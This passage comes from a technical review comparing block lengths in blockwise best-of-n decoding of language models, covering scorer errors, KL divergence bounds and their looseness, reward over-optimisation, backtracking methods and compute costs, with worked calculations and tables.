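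Selection can't find a good response if the base model almost never writes one, so Lin and Zhang's own method, in the last row, inserts tokens that should raise the reward. Whenever entropy exceeds a threshold, it uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token, and the base model continues from there until the next uncertain point. The method repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

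This method controls divergence less than any of the others. The inserted token comes from the reward model's gradient, so it may be extremely unlikely under the base model. Forcing a token with a base-model probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats at that position, more than the total bound for 20 blocks with four candidates each. The blockwise theorem doesn't apply, and the main results include no divergence measurements.

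One of Lin and Zhang's control experiments tests adaptive blocks more directly than their full method does. They removed the gradient and sampled segments from the base model, which left blockwise best-of-n with block boundaries at uncertain tokens. This version scored 93.0% on ARC-Challenge and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as best-of-64, although the method normally considers fewer than ten candidates per segment. On the safety test, 38% of attacks succeeded, compared with 34.3% for best-of-64. Variable segments can therefore save many candidates on reasoning tasks, but the improvement in safety came from the gradient. The experiment had no version with fixed blocks, so it doesn't show whether boundaries at uncertain tokens work better than regularly spaced ones.

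### The defence of fixed blocks

Fixed blocks need only two settings, which determine how much text the system generates for a response of a given length. With a threshold, that amount depends on the prompt. If only one response in a hundred passes, the system needs 100 draws on average, and if nearly all pass, the threshold has almost no effect.

Adaptive rules also need tuning. On 100 safety prompts, Lin and Zhang found that raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 increased the share of successful attacks from 26% to 38%. Hu and colleagues found that thresholds near 1.0 worked best across their models and tasks, but their system does something different at uncertain positions, so the two settings aren't interchangeable. Entropy-based rules also need the base model's next-token probabilities, which blockwise selection doesn't need.

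*Adaptive Blockwise Search* argues that fixed-length blocks are good enough if the scorer can judge partial responses, and that using the model's uncertainty to find boundaries adds unnecessary computation. In its tests with one Llama model, the scores of partial responses correlated more strongly with the final score at each successive block. This supports fixed boundaries, but it also means the scores are least reliable in the opening, where the decaying schedule samples most of its candidates.

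The other advantage of fixed blocks is the blockwise bound, which an operator can compute from n and the length of the responses, without access to any probabilities. Soft selection and a preset schedule of candidates both keep this advantage. Capped resampling also has a bound, but the operator has to count the segments to compute it. Beam search has only a weaker bound, and gradient guidance has none that follows from the number of candidates.

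## How reliable is a score for unfinished text?

The arithmetic in favour of short blocks assumes a prefix scorer that measures exactly how much each block adds. Real scorers make errors, and among candidates of similar value, the highest score usually goes to one that the scorer overrates. Best-of-n takes this risk once per response, while blockwise selection takes it m times, once per block, and every later candidate has to continue from any wrong choice. The arguments for short and long blocks differ first on how much harm these errors do.

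### How errors add up

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus a random error, both normally distributed, and score and true value have correlation ρ. If the winner's score is s standard deviations above average, its true value is on average only ρs standard deviations above average. The error therefore multiplies the expected gain by ρ, but leaves the divergence from the base model unchanged because that doesn't depend on whether the ranking is right.

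If ρ = 0.5 and true values have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring of four candidates then scores 2.06 above average, of which 0.51 is real and 1.54 is error. Over 16 independent blocks, the total gain is 32.9 as measured by the scores, but the true gain is 8.2. The divergence is still 10.2 nats. Only errors that differ between candidates reduce the true gain, because overrating all four by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

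If ρ were the same for every block length, errors would shrink every gain in the noiseless model by the same proportion, and block length would matter no more than before. But ρ may well fall as blocks get shorter, because short candidates differ less in value. Suppose the scoring error has a standard deviation of 2 for every block length. In the 16-block example, that is half the standard deviation of the reward for a complete response but twice the standard deviation for a single block. The table gives original calculations for this case at a divergence of about 10.2 nats.

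| Rounds m | Candidates n | Correlation ρ | Gain without errors | Gain with errors | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.45 | 16.5 | 7.4 | 4L |
| 4 | 34 | 0.71 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 34L |
| 2 | 441 | 0.82 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 441L |
| 1 | about 72,000 | 0.89 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 72,000L |

Selecting among complete responses gains twice as much as selecting among the shortest blocks when the scorer makes errors, compared with less than 5% more when it makes none. Achieving that doubled gain would take an impractical 72,000 complete responses, but about 31 are enough to match the short blocks' gain of 7.4, at a divergence of 2.5 nats instead of 10.2. With a perfect scorer, matching the short blocks took about 30,000 complete responses, so the errors reduce the short blocks' saving in generated text from a factor of about 7,500 to about eight.

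Short blocks still gain more from the same amount of text in this example. With four candidates, 16 rounds gain 7.4, while best-of-4 over complete responses gains only 3.7. Shortening the blocks further, to use 64 rounds, raises the gain only to 8.0 but raises the divergence from 10 nats to 41.

A constant error is only an assumption. Candidates in a late round share most of their text, so the scorer's errors may be similar for all of them, which would have little effect on their ranking. Experiments are needed to determine how ρ changes with block length.

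### How accurate the scorers are

Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on 1,500 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data, in which a human had marked the better reply. Random guessing would pick the marked reply 50% of the time.

| | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

The gap of about eight points on the test pairs understates the difference between the two scorers. Under a normal model, a scorer with correlation ρ orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The test accuracies then correspond to a ρ of about 0.61 for the reward model and 0.40 for CD-Q. Inconsistent human labels lower both figures but leave their ratio at about two thirds. By this rough estimate, CD-Q would achieve only two thirds of the reward model's gain from the same candidates, which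 helps to explain why blockwise selection fell short of best-of-n on the dialogue task.

This test used only complete replies, which are the easiest text for prefix scorers to score. Mudgal and colleagues treat the test as a sanity check and call good performance on it "necessary but not sufficient". They think noisy training data probably explains the low accuracy.

Scorers with similar accuracy on one reward may behave differently on another. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that CD-FUDGE did so badly in blockwise selection for length because its length predictions were noisy. Those predictions were for complete replies, so the scorer only had to estimate the length of the text it was given.

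The transfer experiments are more encouraging. Besides the two larger PaLM 2 models, Mudgal and colleagues tried the CD-Q scorer on a version of the original base model that they had fine-tuned with DPO. With the fine-tuned model, eight candidates per block gave about the same trade-off as 32 with the original, at a total divergence of about 5 nats, half of it from the fine-tuning. A scorer can transfer this way even if it mispredicts the new model's average reward, as long as it ranks the candidates in roughly the right order. However, all these models belong to one family and probably continue a given text in similar ways.

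### Scores partway through a response

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* provides more direct evidence about unfinished text. Using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 prompts from Anthropic's dataset, it compared the reward model's score for the text so far with its score for the finished response, which had up to four blocks of 32 tokens. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, the partial scores therefore put 71% of pairs of responses in the same order as the final scores after one block, and 92% after three.

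Although an ordinary reward model can in principle score fragments arbitrarily, this one's scores carried a good deal of information.

The correlation of 0.51 is between the score and the final reward, which also depends on text that the base model hasn't written yet, so it isn't the ρ of the noisy model. If four independent blocks contributed equally to the reward, even a perfect prefix scorer would have a correlation of only 0.50 after the first block and 0.87 after the third. The first block probably contributes more than the others, since its scores varied much more in the same paper. A perfect scorer might then reach about 0.7, in which case the measured 0.51 would reflect some scoring error.

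The high figures may also overstate how reliable these scores are. The same reward model scored both the unfinished and the finished text, so any mistake it makes consistently raises the correlation. If the calculation pooled different prompts, some of the correlation also comes from differences between prompts, which are irrelevant to selection because it only compares candidates for the same prompt. The experiment also varied the position in the response, not the block length, so it shows that early scores predict the outcome less well, but not whether 16-token blocks would have a lower ρ than 32-token blocks at the same position.

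For mathematics, the paper used blocks of 64 tokens because its scorer evaluated reasoning steps, and 32 tokens were often too few to hold a complete step. The scorer also had less to evaluate when models didn't mark their steps clearly. The shortest useful block may therefore depend on the unit that the scorer was trained to evaluate.

### A correct value for the wrong future

A prefix scorer can also mislead even when its predictions are perfect, because a prefix's value doesn't account for later selections. This lost some reward in the earlier example with openings A and B. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which nearly all of the reward is lost.

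In a version with 20 tokens, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at every position. If the first token is 1, the reward is 1/512 whatever follows. If the first token is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten tokens are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The last ten tokens are all 0 with probability 1/1,024, so opening with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, half the value of opening with 1. A system that always picks the first token with the higher value therefore opens with 1 and gets a reward of 1/512. Sampling complete responses in proportion to their base-model probability times their reward would give an average reward of more than 1/3.

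Beam search doesn't solve the problem. Openings that start with 1 all have the higher value and double in number at each position, so they push out the others even if the search keeps 512 paths.

For blockwise selection with single-token blocks, original calculations give the following results.

| Candidates n | Chance of opening with 0 | Chance of then earning the reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
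| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 25% | 5.6% | 0.016 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 52% | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 99.98% | 0.002 |

As the number of candidates grows, later selections become almost certain to succeed and the first almost certain to go wrong. The average reward rises and then falls, which looks like over-optimisation even though every score is exact.

One remedy is to train the scorer on responses that the blockwise system produced. With four candidates per position, opening with 0 would then have a value of 0.52 instead of 0.001, and the system would choose it. But that value holds only for one combination of n and B, and using the retrained scorer changes which candidates the system selects, which changes the values again.

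It is unclear how often real text behaves like this. The DPO experiment suggests that the problem can be mild, because the scorer had learned to predict the original model's completions and still worked when a differently trained model generated them. Longer blocks also reduce the problem because fewer selections remain after each choice, and it disappears when the block is the complete response.

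### Over-optimisation with a single selection

In the noisy normal model, more candidates always help, although errors in the score shrink the gain. Experiments with complete responses show that with real reward models, more candidates can lower accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using a general-purpose reward model. As the number of candidates increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score stayed high.

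A small average error can hide large errors on rare responses. Suppose a reward model scores responses between 0 and 1 with a root-mean-square error of 0.05, measured over the base model's output. It could still be wrong by 0.5 on one response in a hundred. Such responses seldom appear among a handful of candidates, but some almost always appear among several hundred, and if the reward model overrates them, best-of-n selects one of them.

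Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can fully escape this. Let ε be the root-mean-square error and let C measure how far a better model concentrates on responses that the base model rarely writes. A model that produces only the best hundredth of the base model's output has C = 100. For any method, there are rewards and errors of this size that leave it short of the better model by at least

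¼ × √C × ε.

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.125. The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives up some reward in advance by penalising output that concentrates too heavily on rare responses. As the number of candidates grew, its accuracy on GSM8K levelled off instead of falling.

Softer selection also helps when the scorer is poor. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 responses from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, best-of-n did worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. The effect was small, since the harmlessness scores stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

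Their theory is consistent with this. Their upper limit on the loss from best-of-n depends on the scorer's largest error on any response, while the limit for soft selection depends on an average error that gives large errors extra weight. But best-of-n has the better guarantee when the scorer is accurate.

Both papers study one selection among complete responses. Their results need care when applied to blocks, because repeated selection can be strong even when n is small. Sixteen rounds of choosing among four candidates can diverge from the base model as much as best-of-72,000. By the last round, the text so far may have diverged by 9.5 nats, which means it is typically about 14,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the base model. A scorer trained on the base model's responses has seen very little text of this kind, so its average error on the training distribution is a poor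 guide to its errors here.

Blockwise selection steers towards an overrated response only if the scorer also gives high scores to the partial texts that lead to it, which provides some protection against scoring errors. If a single unusual phrase earns an inflated score, that phrase must still appear in one of the four candidates in some round before it can be selected. Short blocks are most exposed to errors that can build up gradually, such as a slightly higher score for flattery in every sentence.

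### Small errors over many steps

Rohatgi and colleagues call a network that scores unfinished text a "process verifier". They show that errors too small to matter in one step can build up and dominate over a long response.

In their first example, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response earns a reward only if it contains no *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates any text ending in *a*, say by 10%. Sampling each letter in proportion to its base-model probability times the score of the resulting text then produces *a* 52.4% of the time and *b* 47.6%, instead of 50% each. The difference is hard to notice after 100 letters, but after 10,000 the response has about 240 more *a*'s than it should, which is nearly five standard deviations. Every response still earns the reward, but the error changes how often each response appears.

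Blockwise best-of-n with single-token blocks reacts far more strongly to scoring errors, because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. With exact scores and four candidates, a and b tie and each appears 49.4% of the time. If the scorer overrates a by any amount, the share of a jumps to 80%. The divergence rises from 0.35 to 0.56 nats per letter, but c appears as often as before, so the additional divergence does not increase the reward.

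In their second example, the scorer gives an exact value for the text up to the previous token and ignores the newest one. Each token is 0 or 1, and the reward increases with the number of ones. The score is always within a factor of two of the correct one, yet it's useless for choosing the next token because all the candidates receive the same score. Longer blocks largely fix this. With two-token blocks, the score reflects half of what distinguishes the candidates, and ρ is 0.71. With 32-token blocks, ρ is 0.98. So ρ can fall as blocks shorten even when the scorer's errors look modest.

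### Going back instead of choosing later

The late scorer detects a bad token one step after the system has committed to it. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, an algorithm that can backtrack as it takes a random walk through the tree of partial responses. It can add a token or block, with a weight equal to the base model's probability times the new score, or delete the last one, with a weight equal to the current score. If the scores are consistent, the two directions are equally likely. If the scorer gives the current text twice its proper value but scores the continuations correctly, the walk goes back two thirds of the time. The walk enters overrated text too often but also leaves it more often, and these effects cancel.

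If every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the correct value and the final reward is exact, VGB can sample complete responses from a distribution arbitrarily close to the tilted distribution, however long the responses are. The scorer has to predict the average of the exponentiated reward, which avoids the second error described above. If the final rewards aren't exact, or the errors are small only on average, VGB is guaranteed only to produce most of the good responses with reasonable probability.

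The computation needed to generate a complete response with backtracking grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, or the square with a modification, so token-level backtracking over a long response takes a lot of compute. The system also can't show users text that it may still delete.

One experiment compared VGB directly with blockwise best-of-n on completing strings of balanced brackets, starting from 16 round brackets, which were rare in the base model's training data. Rohatgi and colleagues tried blocks of 1 to 16 tokens with 2 to 32 candidates, so that the largest settings used about as many base-model calls as VGB. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers. However, the strings were only 32 tokens long, and the result concerns backtracking more than the choice of block length. Most of the paper's other tests compared VGB with token-by-token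 sampling. In these, VGB's output was usually closer to the target distribution, but VGB used more compute.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measures how far back a system has to go to avoid a mistake, by taking texts where a trained model was about to make one, deleting some of the latest tokens and letting the model continue.

| Tokens deleted | Correct completions |
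|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Deleting one token barely helped, so the problem usually began several tokens before the visible mistake. A system with single-token blocks would already have accepted those earlier tokens before the scorer could detect the problem. With blocks of eight or more tokens, the cause and the mistake would often fall in the same block, so the system could reject them together. Fixed block boundaries would still sometimes separate them, and correcting a mistake that takes a hundred tokens to show would require a much longer block or a way to go back.

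## Does the bound measure the real divergence?

Scoring errors lower the reward that blockwise selection achieves, which is the vertical axis of a trade-off curve. The horizontal axis, KL divergence, can also be wrong. Mudgal and colleagues measured the divergence of the models they retrained with PPO, DPO and IPO, but plotted an upper bound on it for best-of-n and blockwise selection. If the bound overstates divergence more for short blocks than for long ones, short blocks look worse than they are.

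Measuring a retrained model's divergence from the base model is straightforward because both models assign a probability to any response. One can sample responses from the retrained model and average the log-ratio of the two probabilities. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) compares this estimate with a less noisy one. Blockwise selection does not directly give the probability of a response. Calculating it would require knowing how the selected block ranks among all the blocks the base model could have written, not just among the n candidates. Son and colleagues say there is "no straightforward way" to evaluate the divergence, and they also report the bound.

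Single-token blocks are an exception. If the scorer rates every possible next token, the system can rank the whole vocabulary and calculate the divergence exactly.

### When candidates repeat

Suppose the next block is a single token, the base model has only two options, and n = 4. The bound is 0.64 nats whatever the probabilities are.

If the preferred token has a probability of 0.9, selection raises it to 0.9999. The true divergence is

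0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.9) + 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.1) = 0.10 nats.

If the preferred token has a probability of only 0.1, selecting the best of four candidates raises that probability to 0.34, and the true divergence is 0.22 nats. All four candidates are the other token 66% of the time, so there is nothing to choose between. With two options and four candidates, the divergence never exceeds 0.48 nats, about three quarters of the bound.

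Beirami and colleagues limit the gap between the bound and the true divergence from both sides. For a single selection, the gap is at most

2n(n−1) × c,

where c is the probability that two independent draws from the base model are identical. They write c as e^(−H₂), where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Their lower limit depends on ε, the base model's probability for the highest-scoring outcome. For large n it is roughly ln(nε), so the gap grows without limit once nε is well above 1.

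They summarise these results in a rough rule that the formula is accurate when n times the probability of the selected outcome is far below 1, and can be very loose when this product is far above 1. The second example above shows why the rule is only rough, since nε is only 0.4 for the preferred token, but the formula still overshoots by 0.42 nats because the other token is so common.

Two candidates are less likely to be identical when blocks are longer. Suppose every token is an independent choice between two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two draws agree at one position with probability 0.82, and at all B positions with probability 0.82^B. With four candidates, the gap between the bound and the real divergence is then at most 0.04 nats for 32-token blocks and less than 0.0001 nats for 64-token blocks. For 16-token blocks the limit on the gap is 1.0 nats, which is too large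 to be useful because it exceeds the bound itself. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, even 32-token blocks have no useful guarantee. More predictable text therefore needs longer blocks before the bound becomes reliable.

Operators can also use the upper limit to check the bound by counting pairs of identical candidates. A round of n candidates contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the limit equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in that round. Over all rounds, the bound overstates the total divergence by at most four times the average number of identical pairs per response. If one such pair appears in every hundred responses, the bound is within about 0.04 nats of the true divergence. This check needs no probabilities, but it assumes that the scorer ranks blocks consistently and never gives two different blocks the same score.

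The published measurements of the gap are for complete responses. In Beirami and colleagues' Gemma test, the formula was clearly loose for the two of the four prompts with the most predictable answers. One version of the test used the response's own log-probability as the reward, so the highest-scoring response was also the most likely one. This reward makes a large gap more likely than a typical reward would.

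### How a better trade-off can look worse

A toy model shows how much the choice of plotted quantity can matter. A response has 16 independent positions, and at each one the base model writes a preferred token 10% of the time. The reward is the number of preferred tokens, which averages 1.6 without selection. The scorer makes no errors. The figures are original calculations.

| Selection | Candidates n | Divergence bound (nats) | True divergence (nats) | Gain in reward |
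|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every token | 2 | 3.09 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| Complete responses | 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Complete responses | 59 | 3.09 | 2.95 | 3.23 |
| After every token | 4 | 10.18 | 3.48 | 3.90 |

When divergence is measured by the bound, selecting after every token looks poor. At 3.09 nats it gains 1.44, less than half of what best-of-59 gains. But its true divergence is 0.59 nats, and at that divergence best-of-4 gains only 1.27. With two options at each position, selecting after every token produces exactly the tilted distribution, so no method could gain more at the same true divergence.

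The model exaggerates the effect because real tokens usually have more than two plausible options and practical blocks contain many tokens. The same error could still explain part of why Mudgal and colleagues found worse trade-off curves for shorter blocks, but determining how much it explains requires measuring the divergence.

The comparison with retrained models is easier to interpret because Mudgal and colleagues compared the measured divergence of PPO, DPO and IPO with an upper bound for blockwise selection. Using the bound could understate blockwise selection's lead but not overstate it. They also note that their evaluation used the divergence of whole responses, which those three methods optimise directly and their own token-level design does not.

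### Estimating the divergence of each block

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator for best-of-n that needs only the base model's probability for the selected response. It could be applied to blocks as well. Let ε be the base model's probability for the selected block, given the text before it, and let s = (1−ε)^n be the probability that none of n draws produces that block. The estimate for one round is

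s × ( ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ) + (1−s) × ln( (1−s)/ε ).

The formula assumes that the selected block is the best one available and that each remaining outcome is too unlikely to appear twice. The estimate never exceeds the single-selection limit and is almost equal to it when ε is tiny.

The software already computes the token probabilities when it samples a block, and their product is ε. The operator would calculate the estimate after each round, add up the estimates for each response, and average the totals over many responses. The chain rule for KL divergence justifies adding the estimates. The token probabilities must come from the distribution that the system samples from, including any temperature setting.

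In the two-token example, the estimator works well but not perfectly.

| Probability of preferred token | True divergence | Average estimate | Divergence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

In the second case the estimate is 0.63 when the system selects the rare token and 0.10 when it selects the common one, so an estimate from a single response is unreliable. Beirami and colleagues warn that the variance can be high when a rare, high-scoring outcome may or may not appear among the candidates. Averaging over many responses removes most of this variance. With four candidates and 15 rounds, the average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of at most 0.15 nats.

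Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate can't fall below the true divergence. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. A simpler estimate, ln((1−s)/ε), is provably never too low on average. It gives 0.49 nats in the second case, but for improbable blocks it approaches ln n, which is looser than the usual formula. The operator could total the simple estimate and the divergence bound separately and report the smaller total.

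For blockwise selection, Beirami and colleagues suggest only multiplying the usual formula by the number of blocks. Neither Mudgal and colleagues nor Son and colleagues report estimates for individual blocks. Such estimates seem to be rare and may not have been published at all.

Gentle soft selection has a tighter bound that needs no probabilities. Aminian and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R and the temperature is t, the divergence is at most

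ln( n / (1 + (n−1)e^(−R/t)) ).

With four candidates and R/t = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 nats. It could help with short blocks because their values often differ little, but it is looser than the usual formula once the range of values exceeds the temperature.

### Rewards and bounds in robust decoding

Son and colleagues published worst-case rewards and bounds for two block lengths. The table compares their robust method with the equally weighted (uniform) baseline, both steering a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A 256-token block covers a complete reply.

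| Block length B | Candidates n | Bound, robust (nats) | Reward, robust | Bound, uniform (nats) | Reward, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2.87 | 0.68 | 2.82 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.43 | 0.95 | 9.47 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 8 | 18.11 | 1.13 | 18.20 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 | 27.73 | 1.27 | 28.14 | 1.12 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 4 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 8 | 1.94 | 0.74 | 1.91 | 0.61 |
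| 256 | 16 | 3.02 | 0.80 | 2.94 | 0.71 |

Since the bounds for B = 16 are simply about 15 times the single-selection limit, they contain no information about how often candidates repeated.

With the same number of candidates, short blocks give much higher rewards. At nearly the same bound, long blocks do better. 16 candidates with B = 256 give a reward of 0.80 under the robust method, while two candidates with B = 16 give 0.68. This comparison agrees with Mudgal and colleagues' result and has the same weakness.

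How loose the bound would have to be to reverse the order is easier to work out for the uniform baseline, because its ranking doesn't depend on the other candidates. Interpolation between the rows for B = 256 puts long blocks at a reward of 0.60 at about 1.8 nats. Short blocks would match them if their true divergence were also 1.8 nats, instead of the 2.82 given by the bound. With two candidates, a gap that large would require one particular 16-token continuation to have a probability of more than one half in a typical round. That can happen in stock phrases and refusals, but it is probably unusual over a whole conversation. The loose bound may therefore explain some of the long blocks' lead here, but probably not all of it.

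One measurement, however, suggests that the bound is too high. Son and colleagues fine-tuned a model on replies that the robust method had produced with B = 16 and n = 16. The fine-tuned model's reward was 1.00, and they estimated its divergence at 8.48 nats from 16 sampled replies per prompt. The robust method's own curve, which is plotted using the bound, reaches that reward at about 12 nats. The model therefore appears to need less divergence than the method it imitates, as it would if the bound were too high. This evidence is weak, because fine-tuning can also change the model in ways that reduce the divergence needed for that reward.

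In a second experiment, on the more general UltraFeedback dataset, Son and colleagues fixed the number of candidates at 16 and varied the block length from 4 to 128 tokens, with replies of up to 128 tokens. Blocks of 16 and 32 tokens improved the worst-case reward most. For a full-length reply, shortening the blocks from 32 tokens to 4 raises the bound from 7.3 to 58.7 nats, but the 4-token blocks earned less reward. They suggest that the scorer does not distinguish well between such short blocks.

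### What divergence says about other abilities

Even an exact measurement of the divergence would only partly answer the underlying question of whether steering damages abilities the reward doesn't cover. Mudgal and colleagues call KL divergence a "proxy for deterioration of model capabilities". Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound could help risk-management teams guarantee that a deployed model stays close to a safe one.

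For small divergences, there is a real guarantee. Suppose the base model passes some test 90% of the time. Grouping its responses into passes and failures can't raise the divergence, so the steered model's pass rate q must satisfy

q ln(q/0.9) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/0.1) ≤ the divergence.

The pass rate can fall to 74% at worst with a divergence of 0.1 nats, and to 45% with 0.64 nats. From 2.3 nats upwards, it can fall to zero, because a model that wrote only the failing tenth of the base model's responses would have a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Most of the bounds in the table above exceed 2.3 nats.

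That worst case requires a scorer that consistently prefers failing responses. Even with such a scorer, choosing one of four complete responses can raise a 10% failure rate to at most 34%. At larger divergences, the link between divergence and lost ability is an empirical assumption. Divergence can also be only loosely linked to reward. In Son and colleagues' results, a model trained by reinforcement learning on both objectives had a measured divergence of 336 nats and a worst-case reward of only 0.78.

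An upper bound is the right quantity for a safety guarantee, since it is safer to overstate the divergence than to understate it. However, the overstatement biases comparisons between block lengths.

### Other measures of divergence

KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the steered model's responses, so it gives little weight to responses that the steered model no longer produces. Mroueh extended the best-of-n bound to several other measures of divergence. The table gives his formulas for a single selection, with values for 4 and 16 candidates.

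| Measure | Bound | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 12.23 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 7.26 |
| Hellinger | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| Total variation | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any group of responses. With four candidates, no pass rate can therefore change by more than 47 percentage points. Forward KL swaps the roles of the two models and averages over the base model's responses, so it grows quickly when selection nearly eliminates responses the base model would write. Chi-squared divergence gives most weight to the responses that selection amplifies most. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence.

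These measures can give different results when comparing block lengths. In the earlier model with 16 independent blocks and normally distributed rewards, choosing between two candidates for each block had almost the same gain and KL divergence as best-of-59. The other measures, calculated here from Mroueh's formulas, differ widely between the two methods.

| | KL divergence | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
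|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rounds of 2 candidates | 3.09 | 4.9 | 98.8 |
| Best-of-59 | 3.09 | 53.9 | 28.8 |

Short blocks have a much lower forward KL because choosing between two candidates strongly suppresses only the few worst blocks in each round, while best-of-59 makes even a response of median quality almost impossible. This favours short blocks if the concern is that the model will lose kinds of response it used to produce. However, a high forward KL isn't always harmful, since selection is often meant to eliminate bad responses.

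Long blocks do better on chi-squared divergence, which limits how much a scorer's errors can grow under steering. If a scorer has a certain root-mean-square error on the base model's text, its average error on the steered model's text can be up to √(1 + chi-squared) times that value. This factor is 5.5 for best-of-59 and 10 for the 16 short blocks, even though their KL divergences are equal.

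## Which block length wins at equal compute?

Sixteen rounds of two candidates match best-of-59 in KL divergence but generate far less text, so an operator with a fixed budget can't treat the two as alternatives. The practical comparison holds compute equal, and its result depends on what counts as compute. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a budget for searching over unfinished text may count generated tokens, scorer calls or elapsed time. Memory can also be the limit.

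### What counts as compute

If the budget counts generated tokens, equal compute means equal n, which favours short blocks. In the noiseless example, choosing among four candidates for each of 16 blocks gained four times as much as best-of-4.

Measuring compute by scorer calls favours long blocks. Scoring four candidates in each of 16 rounds takes 64 calls, enough to score 64 complete responses. With the scoring errors assumed earlier, the short blocks gain 7.4 and best-of-64 gains 8.4. This measure makes sense when a large model judges text written by a small one.

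Responses also finish sooner with long blocks, provided the GPU can generate all the candidates in parallel. Best-of-100 then takes about as long as best-of-4, but blockwise selection has to pause for scoring after every block. At 50 tokens per second and 0.02 seconds per round of scoring, a 256-token response takes 10.2 seconds with single-token blocks, 5.4 seconds with 16-token blocks and 5.1 seconds with complete responses.

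Short blocks can use less memory. The base model stores intermediate results for every token, which means up to 1,024 tokens for best-of-4 with 256-token responses. If the software keeps only one copy of the shared text, 16-token blocks need at most 304 tokens, made up of 240 tokens of shared text and four blocks of 16. The memory for 1,024 tokens could hold 49 candidates per block, but the divergence bound over 16 rounds would then be 47 nats.

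### A cost example

The table shows the total arithmetic done by the base model and the scorer, calculated for this report with n = 4 and a 256-token response. One unit is the arithmetic the base model needs for one token. The large scorer is the same size as the base model, and the small one is a twentieth of that size. The base model always reuses its earlier results, while the scorer either reuses its own or re-reads the whole response at every call. The figures exclude the prompt and assume that work per token is proportional to model size.

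| Block length B | Large scorer, re-reading | Large scorer, reusing | Small scorer, re-reading | Small scorer, reusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132,608 | 2,048 | 7,603 | 1,075 |
| 16 | 9,728 | 2,048 | 1,459 | 1,075 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,075 | 1,075 |

Block length doesn't change the amount of arithmetic with reuse, but without reuse, short blocks take much more compute when the scorer is large. In that case, four candidates per 16-token block use as much compute as best-of-19, and four candidates per token use as much as best-of-259.

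The compute spent on scoring can reverse the ranking. In the example with scoring errors, 16 rounds of four candidates gain 7.4 at a divergence of 10.2 nats, while best-of-19 uses the same compute with the large scorer and gains 6.6 at 2.0 nats. If the same response is split into 256 blocks, selecting after each one gains 8.2, but best-of-259 gains about 10.1 for the same compute. With the small scorer, the same compute only allows best-of-5 and best-of-28, and the short blocks gain more in both cases, provided that the small scorer is as accurate as the large one.

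### The same number of candidates

Mudgal and colleagues tested equal compute in the first sense, with response length as the reward. They ran blockwise selection on the original base model with n set to 4, 8 or 16, and varied the block length to trace a trade-off curve for each n. They compared these curves with best-of-n at the same n, applied to a model they had already fine-tuned with DPO. Blockwise selection had the better curve at all three values of n, and its lead grew with n.

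This budget counted only the candidates, so it left out the prefix scorer, which at least doubled the arithmetic of blockwise selection. Best-of-n doesn't need that scorer because it can measure length by counting tokens. The budget also left out the compute used for DPO training.

The advantage disappeared on helpfulness and harmlessness. When Mudgal and colleagues applied both methods to the DPO model with n = 4, the trade-off curves were about the same, so the additional selections didn't improve the replies for a given stated divergence.

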